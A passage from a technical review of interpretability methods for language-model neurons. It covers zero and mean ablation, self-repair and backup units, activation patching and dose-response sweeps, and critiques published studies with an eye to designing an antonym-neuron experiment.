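Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its original value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It describes an attempt to reduce a model to the components needed for one task. The reduced model needed more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with their means. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that matter.

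Setting a single MLP neuron to zero is usually less risky, because ReLU and GELU neurons have activations at or near zero on much text. Zero is less typical of a neuron whose average activation is far from zero. Zeroing a large set of neurons is also riskier, because each activation can be normal on its own even if no text would produce the combination.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero and mean ablation directly in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied seven models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each of its 67 grammatical phenomena, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units that responded most differently to the two sentences. They then ablated these units and tested the model on the other half. The units were coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

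| | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 7.6 points | 1.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Mean ablation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |

The losses under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated across phenomena in five of the models (0.988 to 0.999), but less so in Gemma (0.77) and GPT-2 XL (0.54). Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out that average activations were tiny in the five models, about 0.0001 or less, but often well away from zero in GPT-2 XL.

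This experiment is weaker support for treating the two methods as interchangeable than the correlations suggest. As described, the mean was a single number averaged over all units in all layers, not a separate mean for each unit. In five models that number was practically zero, so mean ablation was almost identical to zero ablation. A unit can average 5 or −5 in a model whose overall average is zero, and setting it to its own mean would then be a different intervention from setting it to zero. The random controls are more informative. Mean ablation of random units did over three times as much damage as zero ablation of random units, and most of the extra damage probably came from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two methods were nearly the same in the other models. Ablating the selected units did nearly the same damage with either method, but under mean ablation much less of the damage was specific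 to those units.

### Removing the neurons for a relation

For each relation, Liu and colleagues set their 3,000 relation-specific neurons to zero in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. These were 0.36% of the MLP neurons they considered in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model. They counted an answer to a held-out question as correct if its first two tokens were right.

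In both models, removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, while removing random ones hardly changed it. Accuracy fell to zero only for the relation between a landmark and its country in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues conclude that some neurons are specific to a relation rather than to the people or things in the facts.

The second part of that conclusion is less certain than the first. The held-out facts had new subjects, such as stars the search had not used, but many of their answers could be the same as those in the search, because there are far fewer constellations than stars. A neuron that promotes the names of constellations would pass the test without representing the relation. The results for different numbers of neurons fit this possibility. In the 7B model, zeroing only 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on the instruments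 that musicians play fell by a similar amount. Zeroing 50,000 neurons still left about 20% accuracy on people's occupations. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. An antonym test can avoid the problem by using held-out pairs whose answers did not appear in the pairs used for the search.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment in the 7B model with the top 3,000 units from each weight matrix separately. Units from the gate worked about as well as the mixed set, while units from the second factor had little effect on most relations. Zeroing either factor zeroes the neuron, so the difference must come from which neurons each search found. The gate therefore seems to be the better place to look for neurons that respond to a relation.

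#### How the effect builds up

Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 prompts correctly without the first 1,000 units but incorrectly without all 3,000. The additional 2,000 units might have been the important ones for these prompts, or the model might have needed a share of the whole set. To find out, Liu and colleagues restored the first 1,000 units and zeroed only the other 2,000. The model then answered only 25 of the 103 prompts incorrectly. Sixteen of these came from two relations, the position an athlete plays (11 of 20) and a person's mother (5 of 7). In five relations, with 36 prompts between them, the model made no errors.

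For the other 78 prompts, the model still gave the right answer with either group removed, but not with both removed. Liu and colleagues call this a cumulative effect and link it to redundancy and self-repair, but it can also occur when the groups' contributions simply add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0 logits and each group contributes 2.0. Removing one group leaves a lead of 1.0, and removing both leaves a deficit of 1.0, without any compensation. Measuring logit differences would distinguish the two explanations. If removing both groups reduces the lead by 4.0, the effects are additive. If it reduces the lead by much more, each group was compensating for the loss of the other.

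Liu and colleagues also asked why some facts survive the ablation and others don't. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact occur together in Dolma, a public collection of text they used in place of Llama-2's undisclosed training data. For most relations, the facts that survived had higher counts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 in the 7B model). Common antonym pairs such as hot and cold may likewise survive an ablation that breaks rarer ones.

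#### Effects on other relations, languages and model sizes

Zeroing the neurons for one relation often changed the answers for others. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport damaged answers about the position the athlete plays, but removing the neurons for position did not damage answers about the sport. Some effects were between relations with little in common. For example, removing the neurons for constellations affected answers about which continent a landmark is on. However, average accuracy on other relations barely changed when fewer than 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were removed.

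Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose after removing the neurons for 5 of the other 11 relations. In both models, removing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about company headquarters. Liu and colleagues interpret this as interference, meaning that neurons for one relation can hinder the model with another. That is plausible, but each relation had only 50 test facts, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points. With so many comparisons, some of the small improvements are probably due to chance.

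To test other languages, they translated the held-out questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and zeroed the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy dropped in nearly all the languages, so many of the neurons are not specific to English words. The evidence is weaker for Chinese and Japanese, where the intact models already answered some relations very badly. In one clear exception, zeroing the 13B model's neurons for the countries of landmarks left no correct answers in English but did not have this effect in German.

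The broad results were the same in both model sizes, but Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which relations affected which others, even though both models had the same training data. In the 13B model, relations to do with location shared many neurons. Removing the neurons for countries made answers about continents worse in that model but improved them in the 7B model.

### Removing only part of a neuron's range

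Zero ablation removes all of a neuron's activity, but a neuron may do different work at different levels of activation. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, removed only part of it. In a gated layer, the activation is f(g) times a second factor, where g is the gate's input and f is Swish in their three main models. They replaced g with zero only where it was negative. Because f(0) is 0, this is zero ablation at only those token positions. Many researchers have treated neurons as inactive when g is negative because Swish never falls below about −0.28.

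Kong and colleagues applied this to what they call Wasserstein neurons, whose values of g over ordinary text are furthest from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different values of g for similar inputs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Clamping the top 2% of these neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doubling it in Qwen3 8B required clamping 5%.

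An intervention that does this much general damage might impair any ability, so Kong and colleagues used a second control besides random neurons. They clamped the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did for the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took 20% to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model. They then compared the two interventions on BLiMP, another grammar test called Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), and eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

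| Model | Neurons clamped | TSE | BLiMP | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched control | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Matched control | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Matched control | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

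In Llama and Mistral, removing the top 1% did more damage to grammar than removing the control neurons, but less damage to everything else. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is much stronger evidence of specialisation than a comparison with random neurons, because a difference in overall importance can't produce it. Qwen3 doesn't show the pattern, since removing the top 1% did more damage on both kinds of test, though the gap was larger for grammar. The two grammar tests also suggest that the top 1% has a narrower role than "syntax". Accuracy fell almost to chance (50%) on TSE, which covers only three kinds of dependency, such as subject-verb agreement, but fell only a few points on BLiMP, which covers many more phenomena.

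Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of f(g) wherever it was negative. Changing 2% of neurons this way raised Llama's perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than removing the same values did. They infer that the sign carries essential information. The result is also a case of spoofing, because the reversed values give later layers wrong information.

An antonym study could easily adapt the matched control. Researchers could ablate the candidate antonym neurons, then separately ablate a set of other neurons that raises perplexity by the same amount. They could then check whether ablating the candidates hurts the model's performance more on antonyms, and less on tasks such as synonyms and capital cities, than ablating the other set does.

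### Self-repair and redundancy

An ablation can also have too small an effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have given the models an obvious reason to learn to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the highest-scoring token. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* describes a similar pattern in adjacent layers, where each layer reduces the effect of the one before it.

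Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single attention heads as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. A study of a million tokens of ordinary text found self-repair in many later heads of several models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

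Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to normalisation, which amplifies what is left of the residual stream after an ablation. They estimate, as a rough guide, that this restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally reduce the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "cold" and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the input that made the neuron subtract 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron of this kind, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least a tenth of one head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons involved varied with the text, and for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

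#### Backups and counterweights

It is still unclear whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or were already active before it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups. Their main example is the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Ablating the three heads reduces this difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

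Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. For example, a backup neuron might add 2.0 to "cold" only if "cold" has no support in the residual stream yet. In the intact model, earlier neurons have already provided that support, so the backup's activation is zero, small changes to it may have no more influence than changes to an unused neuron, and ablating it has no effect. An irrelevant neuron can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and the two differ only after the earlier neurons are removed.

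Ahmad and colleagues think that most units that look like backups are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time and stop when it disappears. In their true-or-false task, one or two MLP neurons in each model carried a large part of the verdict. In Llama-3-8B, giving a single neuron the activation it had on the opposite statement removed 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. The contributions of most later units changed steadily with this signal, whereas units that switched on as it disappeared should have stayed flat up to some point and then risen. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between reasonably well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 logits to supporting it by 3.9, but it reached 3.9 only at doses well beyond a full swap.

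In this task, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues swapped an activation for its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a component usually does.

An experimenter can find a counterweight in the intact model by looking for neurons that push against the right answer, but can't find a dormant backup this way because it has no effect until something is removed. Ahmad and colleagues also examined the GPT-2 Small task and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, all as counterweights. However, they studied few tasks and accept that their results don't rule out units that are silent until an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) offers some evidence that both mechanisms operate together.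 The study removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that suppress copying weakened steadily until they had almost no suppression left, while the contribution of backup heads grew. Removing only the direct connection from the ablated heads to the backups did not reproduce that growth, so the backups must have been responding at least partly to something else.

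#### What to make of a null result

Ablating a candidate antonym neuron may leave "cold" as far ahead of "hot" as before for several reasons. Later layers may compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. Other neurons may already have the same effect, so that later layers don't need to react. This redundancy may explain why removing Shilov and colleagues' six "an" neurons one at a time had almost no effect. The inserted value may also have been close to the natural one, or the neuron may matter only for other antonym pairs. If the experimenter averaged over many prompts, gains on some may have cancelled losses on others.

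Some of these explanations are easy to check. The experimenter can compare the inserted value with the original activation and look at the results for each prompt. The experimenter can also measure the neuron's direct contribution by repeating the ablation with all later components held at their original outputs. A large gap between this contribution and the full effect suggests that later components are compensating. This check will show little for an early neuron that acts only through later layers, because freezing those layers also blocks the neuron's normal effect on the answer.

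Because neurons can be redundant or have dormant backups, they need to be ablated together. Gong and colleagues' method measures the effect of ablating each component twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks the components by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Running it on every neuron would take a lot of computation, but a gradient-based version, which compares attribution scores before and after the removal, did almost as well. In an antonym study, one could ablate the leading candidates as a group, score all the remaining neurons again and see which have become important.

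The method depends on starting with the right group. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40, which is no better than guessing. An experimenter who misses the main antonym neurons is therefore unlikely to find their backups.

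## Experiments that set a neuron to a chosen value

Ablation shows how a model behaves without a neuron's signal. To learn what effects the signal can have, researchers set the neuron's activation to a chosen value, often on prompts where the neuron would normally be inactive. The result depends on where the value comes from, which token positions they apply it to, and how far it is from the neuron's usual activations.

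### Choosing the value and the position

An experimenter can insert a fixed constant, multiply the natural activation by a factor, patch in the activation from another prompt, or sweep through a range of values and record the output at each one. Some studies add a constant to the natural activation instead of replacing it. Suppose a neuron's typical activation on antonym prompts is 2.5. The same neuron then ends up in quite different states:

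| Natural activation on the prompt | Set to 2.5 | Doubled | 2.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 2.5 | −2 | 1.5 |

Setting a neuron to a constant can activate it on any prompt, so it suits a test of sufficiency, but it erases the information the natural activation carried about the prompt. Multiplying the natural activation by a positive number keeps that information. It also keeps the sign, which helps with gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. However, multiplying an activation of zero does nothing, so this method can show whether a neuron that already contributes to an answer can contribute more or less, but not what an inactive neuron would do if it were activated.

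Patching uses a value that the model produced on another prompt, one that differs in a known way, so it can carry content that no constant could. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help to add numbers, both in plain sums and in questions such as which month is six months after August. The activations of these neurons rise and fall periodically as the sum increases, so each value suits only some sums and none represents addition in general. Feucht and colleagues also patched part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into questions about months. The model then tended to answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. It gave the expected month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly.

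A similar patch could show what an antonym neuron represents, by taking its activation from "The opposite of fast is" and inserting it while the model processes "Another word for hot is". The model should become more likely to answer "cold" if the neuron represents the need for an opposite, or "slow" if it represents the answer itself.

The effect of setting a neuron also depends on the token at which it is set. An exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, transferred the activations of selected layer-19 neurons from a question about the capital of the state containing San Francisco to the same question about Dallas. "Sacramento" started 6.15 logits behind "Austin" and ended 0.43 behind. About 88% of the effect came from the final token, "is", and most of that probably came from one neuron. But an antonym experiment that sets neurons only at the last token may miss one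 that acts at an earlier token, such as a neuron that marks "hot" as the word to reverse.

Setting a neuron at every position has a different drawback when the model writes more than one word. The neuron's effect recurs at each new token, whether or not it suits the sentence. For example, a neuron that makes "an" more likely, held at a high value throughout, would do so even straight after another "an".

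### Fixed values and the control of language

The best-known early experiment of this kind used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained one to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews to match. Bau and colleagues (2019) altered individual neurons in recurrent translation models and changed properties of the translation such as tense, though they had less success with gender. Neither study used a network with the MLP layers of a transformer, so the results are precedents for the method but aren't evidence about MLP neurons.

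Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, controlled which language a transformer writes by fixing the activations of selected units. For each of six languages, they ranked units by how well their average activation separated that language from the other five. They fixed each of the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 units at its median activation for that language, then had the models write text from only a start marker. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M, from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B and from 15% to 36% in Llama-2-7B.

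The units at the bottom of the ranking have unusually low activations for the language, and fixing them was sometimes essential to producing text in it. In BLOOM, fixing only the top 1,000 units for Chinese reduced the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while fixing only the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. The units include outputs of the attention layers as well as MLP neurons, since the total of 1,359,872 for Llama-2-7B equals the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in its blocks.

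Kojima and colleagues also asked Llama-2-7B to translate English sentences without naming the target language. Fixing the German units at constant values raised the share of German answers from 0% to 66%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt did ask for German, fixing the same units raised the share of German answers from 96% to 99% but lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4, probably because the constants overwrote useful variation between tokens.

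The two smaller models often changed language without translating anything. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German units were fixed. An antonym study could mistake a similar failure for success if it accepted any output related to opposites.

#### Later tests of language neurons

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether setting language-specific neurons to chosen values can make a model better at a task in another language. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English questions about short passages and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. During the test, they set the neurons for that language either to zero or to the mean, 10th percentile or 90th percentile of their activations on Wikipedia text. They selected the neurons with two methods. LAPE picks neurons whose activations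 are above zero in only a few languages, and the other method replaces zero with a high percentile as the threshold. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over the three languages.

| Model and selection method | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | 45 | 30 | 23 | 29 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1, percentile | 45 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 39 |
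| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | 41 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 24 |
| Mistral Nemo, percentile | 41 | 28 | 29 | 40 | 0 |

No setting gave a consistent gain, and many did serious harm. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them also removes information the task needs. They also conclude that setting neurons to zero does little damage. This holds in their results for the percentile method but not for LAPE, where zeroing cut Mistral Nemo's score from 41 to 16. Some of the losses may overstate the harm. When the LAPE neurons for Chinese were set to their means, Mistral Nemo's exact matches fell from 47% to 24%, but a score for partial overlap with the reference hardly changed (74.9 to 74.0), so many of the answers probably had the right content in a slightly different form.

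It is also doubtful that these neurons represent languages as such. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used LAPE to select neurons for Hindi sentences in their native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters. The two sets of neurons barely overlapped. The researchers then set the neurons selected only for the native script to their average values for English. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity on Hindi fell to 0.31 times its original value, which would normally mean that the model had become much better at predicting Hindi. But when they read the output, they found that the model had switched to fluent English. In the larger Llama-3-8B, intervening on the corresponding neurons raised perplexity almost eightfold. A single score can therefore be misleading about what an intervention did, so it helps to read the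 output as well.

Some researchers now adjust a neuron's natural activation instead of overwriting it. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) adds each neuron's average activation for the target language to its natural activation, on the grounds that this is less destructive. Adding the average preserves the differences between tokens, but a neuron already at its average ends up at twice that value. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) blends new values with the natural ones and reports that carefully controlling the direction and size of the change can improve performance across languages.

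### Multiples of the natural value

#### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they scored the MLP neurons at the blank with integrated gradients and kept the few, about four, that scored highly across several phrasings. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28 or rise to about 0.52. Changing neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect.

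Dai and colleagues chose the neurons by an integrated-gradients score that starts from zero. This score measures the effect of zeroing a neuron, so the zeroing result nearly repeats the selection criterion. Doubling is a better test because it sets the neuron to a value outside the range that the score covers. Still, a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any sentence would pass both tests without storing a fact about Ireland.

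Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several". It also reduced the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

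They also found that the change was large enough to alter BERT's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

If a few neurons contained the fact, changing them should usually change the answer. A low rate of changed answers is therefore strong evidence against that idea, though it doesn't prove that the neurons are unimportant.

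#### Doubling neurons in GPT-2 XL

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, used three tests from the psychology of language. In the test of implicit causality, the model should continue "Gary scared Anna because" with "he" but "Gary feared Anna because" with "she". In the test of sound and gender, it should treat invented names that end in a vowel, such as Pelcra, as women's and those that end in a consonant, such as Pelcrad, as men's. In the test of sound and shape, it should match invented words to round or spiky shapes. Duan and colleagues used half the items to find the neurons that contributed most to the logit difference between the expected answer and the alternative. They then zeroed or doubled those neurons' activations on the other half. The table gives the average logit difference on these held-out items.

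| Test | Unchanged | Top 5 zeroed | Top 50 zeroed | Top 5 doubled | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 3.47 |
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

On the first two tests, zeroing or doubling random neurons changed the score by at most 0.03. The test of sound and shape serves as a check on the method, because GPT-2 XL had no reliable preference there. Doubling the neurons that had favoured the expected answers during the search pushed the held-out answers the other way, so the search had apparently picked up noise. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model has specialised neurons for the abilities it shows but not for others. Three tests with 16 to 32 held-out pairs each can't establish that as a general rule, and the preference on sound and gender was only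 marginally significant (p = 0.053).

Pairing the items gives a neuron that always favours "he" a total score near zero, because it gains on one sentence of a pair and loses on the other. An antonym study can control for the same kind of bias by asking for the opposite of "hot" and the opposite of "cold" equally often.

If the effects were proportional to the activations, doubling would add as much as zeroing takes away. For the top 50 neurons in the causality test, zeroing removed 0.56 but doubling added 2.87, about five times as much. The neurons may have compounded one another's effects, since doubling the activation of a neuron in an early layer may raise the activation of one in a later layer, which the program then doubles too. Researchers who use multiples should therefore state whether they multiply the activation from the intact run or the one in the altered run.

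#### From capitals to states

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic description of one high-scoring neuron in layer 23 linked it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied this neuron's activation by each of nine factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

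This is good evidence that a single MLP neuron can determine which of two answers a model gives. The experiment covered many questions, the factors stayed fairly close to the natural value, and the new answer was the intermediate step rather than a random word. If the neuron supports the capital, as its description suggests, the changes came from factors below 1. The result would then show that the answer depends on the neuron, but not that raising the neuron's activation makes the model name a capital when it would otherwise have said something else. The neuron also can't link Texas to Austin specifically, because it adds a multiple of the same vector for every state. It more likely favours capitals over states in general, while other parts of the model determine which capital.

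Arora and colleagues also tested groups of neurons, but only for the Dallas question. They used attribution scores to pick out 257 neurons, then chose 23 of these by hand because their descriptions looked meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and selected one factor between −4 and 4 for each group. Five of the groups changed the top prediction in ways that fitted their labels, while the "state" group changed nothing. For example, with the "Texas" group suppressed, the model named the capital of another state.

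Both selections weaken this evidence. Choosing neurons for their descriptions leaves the role of the other 234 unknown, and choosing different neurons might have supported another account of how the model finds the answer. Choosing the factor afterwards gives each group several chances to succeed. Suppose an experimenter tries 17 factors, from −4 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and each has a 10% chance of producing an answer that happens to fit the label. If the results were independent, at least one would fit 83% of the time. Neighbouring factors give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. A factor of −4 is also a drastic change, five times as large as setting the neurons to zero.

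This criticism applies least to the "Texas" result, because general damage is unlikely to make a model name the capital of a different state. If Arora and colleagues looked for a factor that worked, the failure of the "state" group is also stronger evidence than a failure at a single preset factor would be. A firmer test would choose each group's factor using some questions and apply it to others. It would also apply the same factors to equally high-scoring neurons from the remaining 234.

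### Patching one neuron: "a" or "an"

The clearest early case of patching a single MLP neuron in a language model comes from a weekend hackathon, where Miller and Neo (2023) studied how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has not yet written. They needed a prompt on which the model would confidently predict "an", but found none for the small version of GPT-2. GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64% on a prompt about picking an apple. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

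They first applied the model's output step to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. For the first 30 layers, the model moved towards "a". The logit of "an" then jumped relative to that of "a" at the MLP layer in block 31. Next they ran the lemon prompt, inserted activations from the apple prompt and calculated how much of the original preference each patch restored:

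share restored = (m_patched − m_lemon) / (m_apple − m_lemon)

Here m is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Patching the output of the whole MLP layer in block 31 restored 49% of the difference in m. Patching the layer's neurons one at a time showed that neuron 892 alone restored 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing overall. The patch may have restored only half of the difference because the model was still processing "lemon" everywhere else.

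Two further checks suggest that the neuron's role isn't limited to this prompt. Miller and Neo ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and grouped the positions by the neuron's activation. The higher the activation, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The weights also show how the neuron raises the logit, since its output vector has a larger dot product with the vector for "an" than with that of any other token. No other neuron in the model matches "an" as closely.

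Miller and Neo have causal evidence only for the single prompt. Across varied text they found a correlation, but they did not force the neuron to high values there. The patch also does not show that the neuron computes whether the next word begins with a vowel. The neuron's input weights also match the direction for "an", which suggests that it partly amplifies a signal for "an" already produced by earlier layers.

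A neuron can also look decisive in a patch when others could replace it. Shilov and colleagues found six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that influence the word after "an", not "an" itself. They zeroed nearly every other neuron in the same six layers and measured how far predictions moved from the original (the KL divergence). The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons left, 0.68 with only the strongest left, and 0.06 with all six. The strongest neuron alone produced most of the group's effect, but removing it from the group made almost no difference.

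### Dose-response curves and extreme values

Zeroing and doubling test only two values of a neuron's activation. A sweep tests many, which helps because the effect on the output may not be linear. The Gemma-2-2B project swept a neuron in layer 18 at the last token of the Dallas question and measured the lead of "Austin" over "the", the next most likely word. Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation increased the lead slightly. Setting the neuron to zero, or changing it by a large amount in either direction, reduced the lead. Testing only zero and a large positive value would have shown two drops and missed the range in which raising the activation helps "Austin".

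The direction of the effect also depended on the competing word. Zeroing the neuron reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by about 0.13 logits but increased the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento". These effects were all small and came from one neuron on essentially one question, so they are more useful as a warning about method than as evidence about Gemma. The same project scaled patches between the San Francisco and Dallas questions, from a quarter of the difference in activations to more than the full difference. The effect grew steadily up to the full patch, then levelled off or shrank.

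Normalisation is one reason why curves flatten. Let r be the final residual stream without the neuron's contribution, w the neuron's output vector and a its activation. Llama models divide the sum by its length and multiply it by a constant, the square root of the number of entries d (a learned rescaling of each entry follows, which doesn't affect the argument):

√d × (r + aw) / ‖r + aw‖

As a grows, this approaches √d × w / ‖w‖, which does not depend on r. The prompt's contribution shrinks toward zero, and the model ends up ranking all tokens by the neuron's static scores.

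Suppose, with invented numbers, that r alone puts "cold" ahead of "hot" by 1.0 and each unit of the activation a adds 0.8 to that lead. Suppose also that w is perpendicular to r and that aw is as long as r when a = 20. "Cold" then leads by (1.0 + 0.8a) / √(1 + (a/20)²).

| Activation | Lead of "cold" over "hot" | Part that comes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 0.97 |
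| 20 | 12.0 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 0.20 |

At an activation of 100, the model would rank "cold" far above "hot" even after "The capital of France is". This result would show nothing beyond the neuron's static scores. An extreme value does more harm in an earlier layer, because every later layer then reads a residual stream that points in nearly the same direction for all prompts. Attention heads and neurons that normally distinguish one prompt from another then have little information for doing so. The output may become repetitive or meaningless, but an equally large change to a neuron unrelated to antonyms might have the same effect.

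Moderate values can do similar damage when an experimenter sets many neurons at once. Mistral Nemo gave no correct answers when Mondal and colleagues held a whole set of neurons at their 10th percentile values, which are within each neuron's usual range. Kojima and colleagues found that fixing more units made the intended language more likely, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 units. Beyond that, text quality declined and the sentences eventually became incoherent.

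How strong an intervention must be to change the output is informative. Feucht and colleagues also steered the model's sums by moving the residual stream along the periodic directions that represent them. They used ten times the natural size of the signal to change the answers, and they suggest that these directions alone may not fully override later computation.

Interpreting a sweep requires knowing the neuron's normal range of activations, for example the 1st to the 99th percentile on ordinary text. The best evidence for an antonym neuron would be a lead of "cold" over "hot" that grows steadily within that range, with similar curves for word pairs not used in the search. The experimenter should also measure perplexity on unrelated text at each setting. If perplexity rises just as the answer changes, the intervention may simply have damaged the model. If random neurons are used as controls,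 setting them should change the residual stream by as much as setting the candidate does.

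## What has been found about antonyms

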